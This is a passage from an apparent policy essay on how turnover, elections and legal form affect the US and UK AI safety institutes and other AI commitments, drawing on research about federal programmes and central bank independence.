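Raman formally leads the institute, but much of its direction now comes from elsewhere. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the institute six months earlier. They are Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to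 the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. In November, ABC News described the new reporting line as informal.

Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being close to the president could bring the institute attention and money. For institutional memory, the number of people who move matters as much as where they go. If each employee cost $250,000, the institute's $10 million in annual funding would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing, so three senior officials would hold a sizeable share of its knowledge. After moving to the White House, they could still answer questions if someone at the institute knew to ask them.

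### The work that carried on

Much of the work survived all this, and some of it grew.

| Work | Under Kelly | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements to test developers' models | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Both renegotiated, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added in May |
| Tests of whether attackers can hijack AI agents | First experiments published in January 2025 | An automated system that searches for new attacks |
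| Task force on national security risks | Set up in November 2024 | Still running, with the institute in the chair |
| Public reports on how models perform | Reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024 | Stopped by June |

The agreements are the clearest case. MeriTalk reported in May that the institute had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to suit the new administration's priorities and had signed three more. Johnson notes in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that staff were already working informally with OpenAI and Anthropic early in the Trump administration. Staff at both the companies and the institute knew how the testing worked, so either side could remind the other how it worked.

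Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March describe the institute's written agreements with AI developers. The agreements provide access to models before and after release and a confidential exchange of results, and they waive the companies' terms of service so that testers may try to break a model's safeguards. A new director inherits these rights without having to ask for them again. The slides also list agreements with research bodies, including METR and the RAND Corporation, and a consortium of more than 290 organisations.

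The slides are dated 27 March, before Burns or Fall arrived, and introduce the institute through its chief of staff, Andrew Kane. The testing programme was therefore already running by then. Fall had been in the job only weeks when the three new agreements came out, and the negotiations with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are unlikely to have begun and ended in that time. Staff who were there before Fall probably did most of the work.

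It is harder to say how much of this continuity is due to career staff. A chief of staff can be a career official or a political appointee. The administration also wanted the work done. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions, including one to build and maintain evaluations of national security risks. The companies also had reason to cooperate, since the government could otherwise regulate them. The staff made it possible to resume the work quickly, but a hostile administration could still have ended the programme.

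The halt to publication shows that limit. The same Action Plan told NIST to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate, and the March slides list reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration then directed the institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The administration made this decision while Fall was in post and staff still knew how to write the reports, so a better handover would not have prevented it.

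The halt in publishing reports will still damage the institute's memory. When a report is published, journalists, universities and foreign agencies keep copies, and Corbett and colleagues' work suggests that such outsiders often preserve what a government loses. Unpublished reports exist only in the institute's files and in the memories of the people who wrote them, some of whom have already left. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

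### Steadier leadership in Britain

The British institute had an easier time in the same years. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the task force that preceded it in 2023 and was still the institute's chair in late 2025, after a general election had replaced the Conservative government with a Labour one. During 2025, Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the civil servant Oliver Ilott as director. But Geoffrey Irving stayed as chief scientist and Jade Leung as chief technology officer, so Beaumont had colleagues who could explain what the institute had done and why.

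The British institute's larger budget probably helped. According to ABC News, the American institute's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, far above ordinary civil service pay, and recruited Irving from Google DeepMind and Leung from OpenAI. But a big budget doesn't necessarily keep the people it attracts. To compare retention, a designer would want the median time that technical staff stay, because headcount can rise every year while experienced people leave.

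Politics also explains much of the difference. The Labour government changed the institute's name and emphasis, but it did not object to the people who ran it and had no reason to check whether they had worked for a company it disliked. The American institute might have lost its directors even with eight times the money, but a larger budget would have helped more with replacing the knowledge they and their colleagues took with them.

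### What a designer can do

An overlap between the old director and the new one is the cheapest protection. For a post that pays $200,000, a month with both in the office costs under $17,000. But both have to be available. Kelly left with no successor in place, and a government that has just dismissed someone seldom wants that person to train the replacement. Before each presidential election, American law requires agencies to put a senior career official in charge of preparing the transition and to have a succession plan for their senior political posts. That should be useful in January 2029, but none of the departures in 2026 was related to an election.

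A more dependable arrangement is a career deputy who stays when directors change and takes over automatically when the director's post is vacant. Lewis's results support this indirectly, since long tenure and experience in the same bureau were associated with better management. The British case also fits, with a chief scientist in that role. In the United States, the institute's acting head has a whole agency to run, whereas a deputy would have had only the institute. But a deputy can become a bottleneck, or become so identified with the old policy that a new government stops listening. Having two people who know the reasons for past decisions is safer. In the earlier illustration, this would raise the chance that at least one remains after three years from 0.51 to 0.76.

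Written reasons also take little effort, but people change what they say when someone is keeping a record. The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee, the FOMC, learned in 1993 that full transcripts of its meetings would be published after five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after. It found that members prepared more thoroughly but also became more inclined to conform, and judged the improvement in preparation to be the larger effect.

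An AI institute should therefore keep a short record of each major decision and delay releasing these records. Each should state the decision, the rejected alternatives, the evidence used and what would justify a change. Hardt's NATO officials suggest recording mistakes without naming who made them. Otherwise staff will keep the most useful lessons in private notebooks. Delaying release also protects security, because a description of why a test failed to catch a model's hacking skills would help an attacker.

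Reusable tests preserve knowledge in a form that newcomers can run. For its work on hijacking, the US institute built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and then released an improved version of the code for others to use. The British institute similarly released Inspect, a free toolkit for evaluations. If either institute lost half its staff, outside researchers could still run the tests and explain them to the replacements. Using the same test for several years also produces comparable scores, which are needed to track a risk that builds slowly.

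But such tests go out of date. According to the NIST slides, security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are, because they use a fixed list of attacks while real attackers adapt. The institute responded with a system that evolves new attacks against each model and measures how much effort a successful one takes. Its staff still have to understand the system well enough to notice when its attacks no longer resemble real ones, so even the best test suite can't replace all the people who built it.

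An experiment in Mexico suggests that higher pay helps governments recruit. The government advertised the same public jobs at salaries that varied randomly by place, and Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi analysed the results in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013). The higher salary attracted abler applicants, who were no less motivated to serve the public. Their estimates imply that 10% more pay increases the number of people willing to take such a job by about 20%. The experiment didn't measure how long people stayed, but the Institute for Government found that British officials change jobs to get a rise, which suggests that higher pay would also help keep them.

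No government will match the pay at a leading AI company. The ordinary US federal scale stops just short of $200,000, and experienced researchers can earn several times that in industry. Governments can more realistically reward each further year in the same post, so that the people who built the tests don't leave for a slightly better-paid job in another department. If only one of these measures is possible, it should probably be the deputy, who can press for the others.

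### When forgetting helps

Institutional memory preserves mistakes as well as knowledge. An institute that formed its view of AI risk in 2023 might still be testing for the same few threats in 2029, with long-serving staff explaining to each newcomer why this is right. James March, a theorist of organisations, modelled this mechanism with a computer simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991).

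In March's model, the world consists of a set of facts, each either true or false. Every member of the organisation holds beliefs about them, and the organisation has an official view. Members gradually adopt the official view, which in turn moves towards the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even on points where everyone is wrong.

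Newcomers restart an organisation's learning. They know less on average than the people they replace, but they are sometimes right where the organisation is wrong. March found that modest turnover improved knowledge in organisations that taught recruits their views quickly. Turnover mattered more when the facts kept changing, because the knowledge of an organisation without newcomers then became steadily less accurate. AI changes faster than almost anything else governments regulate, so this is a serious argument against keeping the same people for too long.

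March's model is a simulation, and in the Brazilian schools disruption was harmful on average. The two results are compatible because March's organisations gain from replacing a few members at a time, while a new mayor in Brazil could replace a head teacher and much of the staff at once. A stable staff with a new director every few years might gain from turnover while avoiding that kind of disruption.

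To benefit from newcomers, an organisation needs time to learn from each one. The US institute has had little chance to learn from its new directors. Burns, who had published research on how to find out what AI models know, might have questioned some of the tests, but was gone in four days. Fall had three months, which was enough to sign agreements that others had prepared.

Written reasons also make old mistakes easier to correct. If the files contain the evidence behind a threshold, a new director can check whether that evidence still holds instead of just obeying or ignoring the threshold. Each record should therefore include a date by which someone who did not make the decision must review it.

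## What happened to AI commitments when governments changed

Good records and a long-serving deputy can't protect a commitment from a new government that understands it and wants something else. The EU elected a new Parliament in June 2024, and Britain, the United States and Canada held national elections in the following ten months. Of the AI commitments that governments had made by then, one ended on a new president's first day, two continued under new names, and others changed long after the elections, under people who had been in office for years.

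### Why elections may discourage slow policies

Elections can also stop a government from making a commitment in the first place. Most AI commitments require it to spend money or restrict companies now to prevent harm later. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) studied the history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to understand when elected governments accept this kind of trade-off.

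*Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014) summarises Jacobs's answer as three conditions for long-term policy investment. The government must be fairly safe from losing office. Political elites must broadly agree that the policy will pay off and is unlikely to fail. The well-organised groups that would bear the cost must find the long-term bargain attractive enough, which is less likely when they can gain something immediately at others' expense. If any of these conditions is missing, the investment is less likely.

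AI policy does badly on all three. The Biden administration issued its main AI order a year before an election. Experts disagree about how large the risks are and when they will arrive. The companies that would pay for testing and delay are few, rich and easy to organise. After Cédric O's warning about Mistral, French ministers had an immediate national loss to weigh against a distant benefit for everyone.

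Security in office is different from a long term. A government that expects to win again can plan ten years ahead even with elections every four years, while one that expects to lose may not plan beyond the next budget. Boston points out that even the most far-sighted leaders can't bind their successors.

### Relief, preparedness and votes

The best-known evidence that voters discourage preparation comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matched federal disaster spending in US counties with the counties' votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It removed nationwide swings and compared each county with itself over time, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods would not distort the result.

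Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending, such as on flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Federal spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

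Healy and Malhotra then estimated the return on preparedness spending. A 1% increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle, a saving of $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per dollar within four years. Flood defences keep working after that, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings. Assuming 4% interest and a 6% yearly loss in the projects' value, they reached a total of about $15 per dollar. This is an average, and they accept that an additional project would probably save less.

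The clearest difference in the article's results was that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Longer terms would do little to change that. Despite the article's title, the results don't show that voters think only of the near future. If the problem were that benefits arrive after the president has left, voters should reward projects that start and finish within one term, and they didn't. Spending in the last year before an election also had no noticeably different effect from spending over three years.

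In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that the public does want disaster prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities favoured spending more on it even if that meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. People may answer surveys more responsibly than they vote, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as others. They suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention and that politicians underestimate how much voters want it.

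Both findings can be true. Voters may want prevention and still not reward it, because nobody tells them who funded it. In that case, a government would get credit for testing AI models only if the public heard about the tests, and the US institute stopped issuing public reports in 2026, which removed one of the few ways the public could learn about them. The comparison with floods is limited, though, because voters have seen many floods and no AI catastrophe.

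### Five commitments in five legal forms

The table sets out what happened to five AI commitments around the elections of 2024 and 2025.

| Commitment | Legal form | What changed | What survived | What survival depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | President's order | Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Some guidance and programmes begun under it | Older laws, and users who wanted the programmes |
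| US AI Safety Institute | Office inside a standards agency | The Commerce Department gave it a new name and aims in June 2025 | Testing and agreements with companies | The department's support and yearly funding |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Office inside a ministry | Labour renamed it in February 2025 | Senior technical staff and most of the research | Support from both main parties |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Bill in Parliament | It lapsed in January 2025 | Rules for the government's own use of AI | A directive that ministers can amend |
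| EU AI Act | Law in force | The Digital Omnibus postponed its high-risk duties in July 2026 | The Act itself, and its duties for general-purpose models | The need for a majority to change it |

### The American order and the American institute

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and gave federal agencies a long list of tasks. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office, as the Republican platform had promised, and the reporting requirement ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but had not finalized it.

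Some of the order's other results lasted. A 2024 White House memorandum told agencies to notify people affected by government AI, let them opt out, and give them human review and a way to appeal. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), the memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 kept appeals, human oversight and the agencies' inventories of their AI systems, but removed notice and opt-out. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires the White House budget office to issue guidance of this kind, so the new administration could not repeal the memorandum without replacing it.

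The order had also required the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power and data. The program continued after the order ended, and in June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Universities wanted the computing time and no company had reason to object, whereas the reporting duty had no such supporters.

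The revocation also left the AI Safety Institute in place, because the Commerce Department had created it, not the order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included serving as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and, as Kraus notes, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents the change as a continuation of the core mission with support from both parties. MacKenzie writes for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the institute to have more resources and so has reason to stress continuity. The testing agreements that the institute renewed in 2026 mostly support MacKenzie's reading.

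The institute has since changed its name again. By October 2026 Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Support for the institute is broad, but until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can rename it, redirect it or move its staff.

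### Britain and Canada

The British institute grew out of a task force that the Conservative government launched in 2023 with £100 million. Labour won the election of July 2024 and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Its stated aims also narrowed. Kraus contrasts the institute's new statement that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" with its 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

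The institute had no statutory protection, but it survived because Labour agreed with the Conservatives that Britain should test advanced models. Its work on security, which both parties valued most, continued. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but in August 2025 Kraus found that the government was still delaying legislation.

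Canada's commitment never became law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill. The act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce their risks. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign and ended the parliamentary session, which killed every unfinished government bill. The Liberals stayed in power by winning the April election under Mark Carney, but they did not reintroduce the bill that year.

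Two other Canadian measures lasted because they did not need Parliament's approval. The country's AI safety institute, founded in late 2024, kept working. A directive from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, still governs how federal departments use automated decisions, though the Board could change it without a vote in Parliament.

### The European delay

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, after more than three years of negotiation, and its duties take effect in stages. Those for stand-alone *high-risk* systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed these duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into products with their own safety rules by twelve months, to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU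 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Ursula von der Leyen was president of the European Commission when it proposed the Act in 2021 and still president when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The official reason was that the detailed technical standards companies needed to show compliance were late. But pressure had been building for months. Kraus notes that by August 2025, Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause, the Commission had withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and the Trump administration was lobbying against the Act.

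The amendment did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for the gravest risks. It also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. A government hostile to the whole Act would have wanted larger changes.

### Changes of course within one presidency

American AI policy changed repeatedly in 2026 under the same president. In the middle of the year, the administration restricted Anthropic's models and then withdrew the restriction. By then it had also stopped the institute's public reports.

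Trump's statements also changed. On 14 September he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). On 4 December he said that AI might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

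These remarks are compatible, since all of them fit a president who dislikes regulation, worries about China and has begun to accept that AI carries some risk. But an official planning the institute's next year could have drawn opposite conclusions in September and in early November. Giella also describes a September executive order requiring agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". Even this change in vocabulary took effect unevenly, and some agencies were still using "AI" in December.

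### How long federal programmes last

Five commitments are too few to show what usually happens. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked what happened to all 2,059 US federal programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Many scholars had assumed that a programme, once enacted, would almost never end.

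In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of being changed or ended, including a 1% chance of being ended. Over the decade, that leaves 60% to 66% of programmes unchanged and about 90% still in existence in some form. The risk fell after ten years, which Howell and Berry attribute partly to the interest groups and officials who gather around a programme and defend it.

Programmes were more likely to be cut when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, and the risk was greater the more the new Congress differed from the one that had created the programme. Cuts rose sharply in the first year of Ronald Reagan's presidency and again after the Republicans won Congress in the 1990s. When the majority party lost 10% of its seats, programme spending fell by about 4%.

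Elections that returned people with similar views did less harm to programmes than elections that brought in opponents, which supports changed preferences as a cause more than elections themselves. The age effect may be partly an illusion, because the weakest programmes end early and those that reach their tenth year were probably popular from the start. A summit declaration lacks the laws and budgets these programmes had, so its yearly risk of being abandoned is presumably higher.

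### Fast and revocable, or slow and durable

Gaikwad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI policy by comparing legal forms. They distinguish *visibility*, what a government knows about its own AI systems, from *recourse*, what an affected person can do, such as finding out that an agency used AI or getting a mistake corrected. They find that executive measures for visibility came quickly and lasted across administrations. Executive measures for recourse also came quickly, but a new government could revoke them. Recourse written into statute took longer to arrive but was durable.

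North Carolina shows why executives move first. The governor could order agencies to list their AI systems without anyone's approval. A right to sue or complain requires legislation, and the two relevant bills have not advanced since spring 2025. One member of the state's AI council said that "the strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". State agencies must notify people who may be affected by their AI, but the policy creates no enforceable right.

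The paper compares the United States, the EU and Canada in only one paragraph, so the pattern it describes is plausible more than established. The American evidence is also ambiguous. Trump's first administration ordered the inventories in December 2020, and they survived under Biden and again under Trump. But in December 2022 Congress required them for five years through the Advancing American AI Act, which may partly explain why they survived. That requirement expires in December 2027, which will show whether agencies keep the inventories when no law obliges them to.

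Legal form can't explain the April 2025 memorandum either. The requirements for appeals and notice had the same legal status, but the administration kept appeals and dropped notice. That status allowed it to keep or drop either one, so its preferences decided the outcome.

The EU's delay of its AI Act is a harder test of durability. Formally, the Act has been as durable as Gaikwad and colleagues suggest. Its opponents needed a Commission proposal and majorities in both the Parliament and the Council to get a postponement, whereas Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with one signature.

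However, the people these rules are meant to protect have so far been covered for longer by the US notice requirement than by the EU's duties for high-risk systems. US agencies had to meet the 2024 memorandum's requirements from December 2024, and its replacement removed the notice requirement four months later. The EU's duties have not yet applied. If they start on time in December 2027, then by April 2028 they will have applied for as long as the US requirement did. The EU also changed its law fairly quickly. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, much less than the Act itself.

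Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. The state postponed it once, then replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, with a law that starts in January 2027. The new law still provides for consumer notice, correction and human review, though only the attorney general can enforce it. Governor Jared Polis, who signed the original law, was in office throughout, and by 2025 he supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

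A statute therefore seems most exposed between the day it passes and the day its duties begin, when companies can foresee the costs but nobody has yet received a benefit worth defending. This fits the finding that young programmes are the most vulnerable, and it suggests that a statute may not be durable as soon as it passes.

### Short terms, changed preferences or outside pressure

If short terms were the main cause, losses would cluster around handovers and would include commitments that few people opposed. Canada's bill fits this pattern best, since it died after two and a half years in Parliament because a prime minister was leaving. But the same party could have revived it within months, and its failure to do so suggests that ministers had lost interest. The EU delay, the Colorado replacement and the American changes of 2026 all took place under leaders who had been in office for at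 least a year.

Changed preferences explain more of these reversals than short terms of office do. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 because his party opposed it and had told voters so. No election forced Colorado Governor Jared Polis or the European Commission to change course. They appear to have concluded that rules they had supported would cost too much or couldn't be made to work on time.

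Outside pressure often changed governments' preferences on AI policy, but this is hard to prove. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute shortly after JD Vance attacked AI safety in Paris, and seven months after its own election, which suggests American influence. Yet the Labour government was already moving in that direction, having published a plan to speed up the use of AI in January 2025, a week before Trump took office. In Brussels, late standards and American lobbying both pushed towards delay, and either one alone might have caused it.

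Short terms still matter because they limit how old a commitment can be when its opponents take office. Executive Order 14110 was less than fifteen months old when Trump revoked it. With four more years, the Biden administration would probably have finished the Commerce Department's reporting rule. A successor would then have had to repeal it through rule-making, and opponents of the repeal could have challenged it in court. Companies would also have been filing reports for years and might have come to accept the requirement.

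The US institute will be just over five years old when a new president takes office on 20 January 2029, still within the decade in which federal programmes are most at risk. Unless Congress has passed something like the June bill by then, the institute's survival will again depend on what a new commerce secretary thinks of it.

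## Choosing term lengths and protection from dismissal

Congress could give the institute's director a fixed term longer than a presidency and *removal protection*, a legal rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes. Central banks are the usual model, and economists have a precise theory of why this arrangement helps them. It has become much harder to copy in the United States, because a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 probably lets the president dismiss the heads of most agencies that regulate private companies.

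### Why a government might tie its own hands

A government can break a promise even when its goals haven't changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, paying for the defences becomes sensible, and builders who foresee this ignore the announcement. Kydland and Prescott called such a policy *time-inconsistent*, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted.

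Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the argument for inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected. The government dislikes inflation but would like output to be *k* per cent above normal, so it tries to minimise

loss = π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and λ is the weight the government puts on output. Once expectations are fixed, a little extra inflation looks worthwhile to the government. People learn to expect it, and inflation settles at λk. If k is 4 and λ is 0.5, the country has 2% inflation and gains no output from it.

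Kenneth Rogoff's solution, in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), was to appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4%. But the banker also does less to offset shocks. If a shock would cut output by 3%, the government would tolerate enough inflation to limit the loss to 2%, while Rogoff's banker would let output fall by 2.7%.

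Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegating monetary policy only moves the problem, because a government tempted to inflate is also tempted to overrule or dismiss the central banker. In theory, then, delegation requires both a long term and protection from dismissal.

### Whether AI risk is enough like inflation

The flood plain example applies easily to AI. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that fails a safety test. A company then spends billions on a model that narrowly fails, and blocking it would eliminate jobs and help foreign rivals. A government that valued growth highly would grant an exception. Companies that expected an exception would spend less on safety from the start. An official known to refuse exceptions could therefore make models safer without blocking many of them.

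Few of the reversals in earlier sections fit this pattern, though. Donald Trump had never made the promise in Executive Order 14110. Governor Polis and the European Commission did go back on rules they had supported, as the theory predicts, but they may have done so because they learned that the rules were badly designed.

Inflation also has features that AI risk lacks. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for giving a task to an independent agency. Legislators must be able to specify the goal, public preferences about it should be fairly stable, experts should be confident that the agency's tools work, and the agency shouldn't make large choices about who gains and who loses.

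Price stability meets these conditions fairly well, because a parliament can set a 2% target and check a monthly figure. The risk of losing control of AI has no comparable measure, and a year without a catastrophe could be the result of good regulation, good luck or the absence of any real danger. Any decision to hold back a model imposes a large loss on one company and may hand the market to another. Rogoff's conservative central banker also has no agreed equivalent, since people who disagree about the danger would disagree about how cautious the official should be. A government that thought the risks were exaggerated could give a long term to an official who shared that view.

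The theory fits the narrower task of publishing test results much better. A government benefits from a reputation for honest reporting, but it is tempted to suppress a particular result that embarrasses it or a company it favours. Most people can agree that reports should be accurate and punctual, and outsiders can see when one is missing. A protected official could have refused to carry out a decision like the US institute's halt to public reports in 2026.

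### How long a new government waits for a majority

A board can slow a change of policy further through *staggered terms*, which end in different years so that one government can't replace everyone at once. With *n* seats and terms of *T* years, a seat comes free every *T/n* years. A government that needs *m* seats for a majority therefore waits up to

m × T / n years

If terms are evenly staggered and members serve them in full, replacing a majority of a five-seat board with five-year terms takes up to three years (3 × 5/5). For the Federal Reserve Board, which has seven seats and fourteen-year terms, it takes up to eight years (4 × 14/7).

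| Board | Longest wait if everyone serves a full term | Wait if members serve half their term on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seats, 5 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 seats, 7 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 7 seats, 7 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 7 seats, 14 years | 8 years | 4 years |

The exact wait depends on when terms expire. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* lists terms that expire in January of every even year from 2028 to 2040. For a president who takes office in January 2029, the first term would expire after one year and the fourth after seven.

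But governors rarely stay that long. Brookings puts the median at a little over five years, but the formula uses the mean, which is about seven at most. With a mean of seven years, the expected time to make four appointments is 4 × 7/7, or four years, which is half the figure based on the legal term.

Some of those appointments will replace the president's own earlier appointees, so the actual wait is a little longer. If every governor were equally likely to leave at any moment and served seven years on average, a president would have about a 36% chance of replacing at least four of the seven inherited governors within one four-year term. If every governor served a full term, the chance would be zero.

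The current Federal Reserve Board shows how much single departures matter. Two of Trump's first-term appointees, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, were still governors when he returned to office in 2025, so he needed only two more seats for a majority. Adriana Kugler opened one by leaving about five months early. Fortune (2025) reported that dismissing Lisa Cook, a Biden appointee, would have opened the other and given Trump a 4–3 majority in his first year back. Without her dismissal, the next seat scheduled to open is Jerome Powell's, in January 2028.

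Most Federal Reserve chairs leave the board when their four-year term as chair ends, which gives the president a seat to fill early. Powell instead stayed on as a governor in May 2026, the first departing chair to do so in more than seven decades, according to Quartz (2026). Trump had named only three of the seven governors, as Kitco (2025) had predicted.

The Senate can also lengthen the wait. In *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, Irwin (2026) expects the new Democratic majority to block nominees it considers too close to the administration. A governor whose term has ended may stay until a successor takes over, so Powell could remain beyond January 2028 if the Senate blocks a nominee. An AI board needs the same rule so that its seats don't stand empty during such delays.

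Even with staggered terms, the government that creates a board normally fills every seat at the start, shortening some of the first terms to begin the rotation. If a president appointed all seven members of an AI board in 2027 on the Federal Reserve's pattern, those appointees would hold the majority until about 2035 unless some left early. Their long majority would be an advantage only if the founding government was right about AI.

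### What central banks show about tenure

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries for independence and counted how often each bank changed its governor between 1950 and 1989. Industrial countries with more legally independent central banks had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made little visible difference to inflation, but frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation.

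Argentina's central bank governors lasted about thirteen months on average. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that a central bank loses its independence when average tenure falls below four or five years, because governors are then replaced when governments change. Many of these governors left before their legal terms ended.

Inflation may also cause the turnover, since a government can blame the governor for rising prices. In *When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (2010), which covers 137 countries, Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found that higher inflation, elections and political instability all made a replacement more likely. Unstable countries might have had both high inflation and frequent changes of governor whatever their laws. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that low inflation comes from a financial sector that opposes inflation and defends the central bank.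 AI safety has no lobby as strong as the financial sector.

Later work makes it more plausible that dismissals contribute to inflation. Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu (2011) found that inflation rose when a government replaced a governor early with a political ally, but not when the successor was someone else. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) also found lower inflation under more independent central banks in 118 developing countries, using more recent data than Cukierman and colleagues had. Neither study was an experiment, and governments that respect a governor's term probably behave better in other ways.

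For an AI body, the successor's independence matters as much as the length of the term. Requiring an independent panel to propose candidates, or a legislature to confirm them, might protect the body more than adding two years to the term.

### Dismissal in the United States after June 2026

From 1935, American regulators relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a Supreme Court ruling that let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The commission's five members have seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

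In 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic appointees, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, giving no such cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, so anyone who exercises it must answer to the president. According to the official summary of the ruling, the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases itself and sues in court. The staggered terms in the table above do not protect a commission like this, because a president can remove every opponent in one day.

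In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay at the Federal Reserve for now. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denies. Roberts noted that it was the first attempt to fire a governor in the bank's 111 years. The majority held that the Federal Reserve's removal protection is constitutional because the bank continues the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept out of the president's control.

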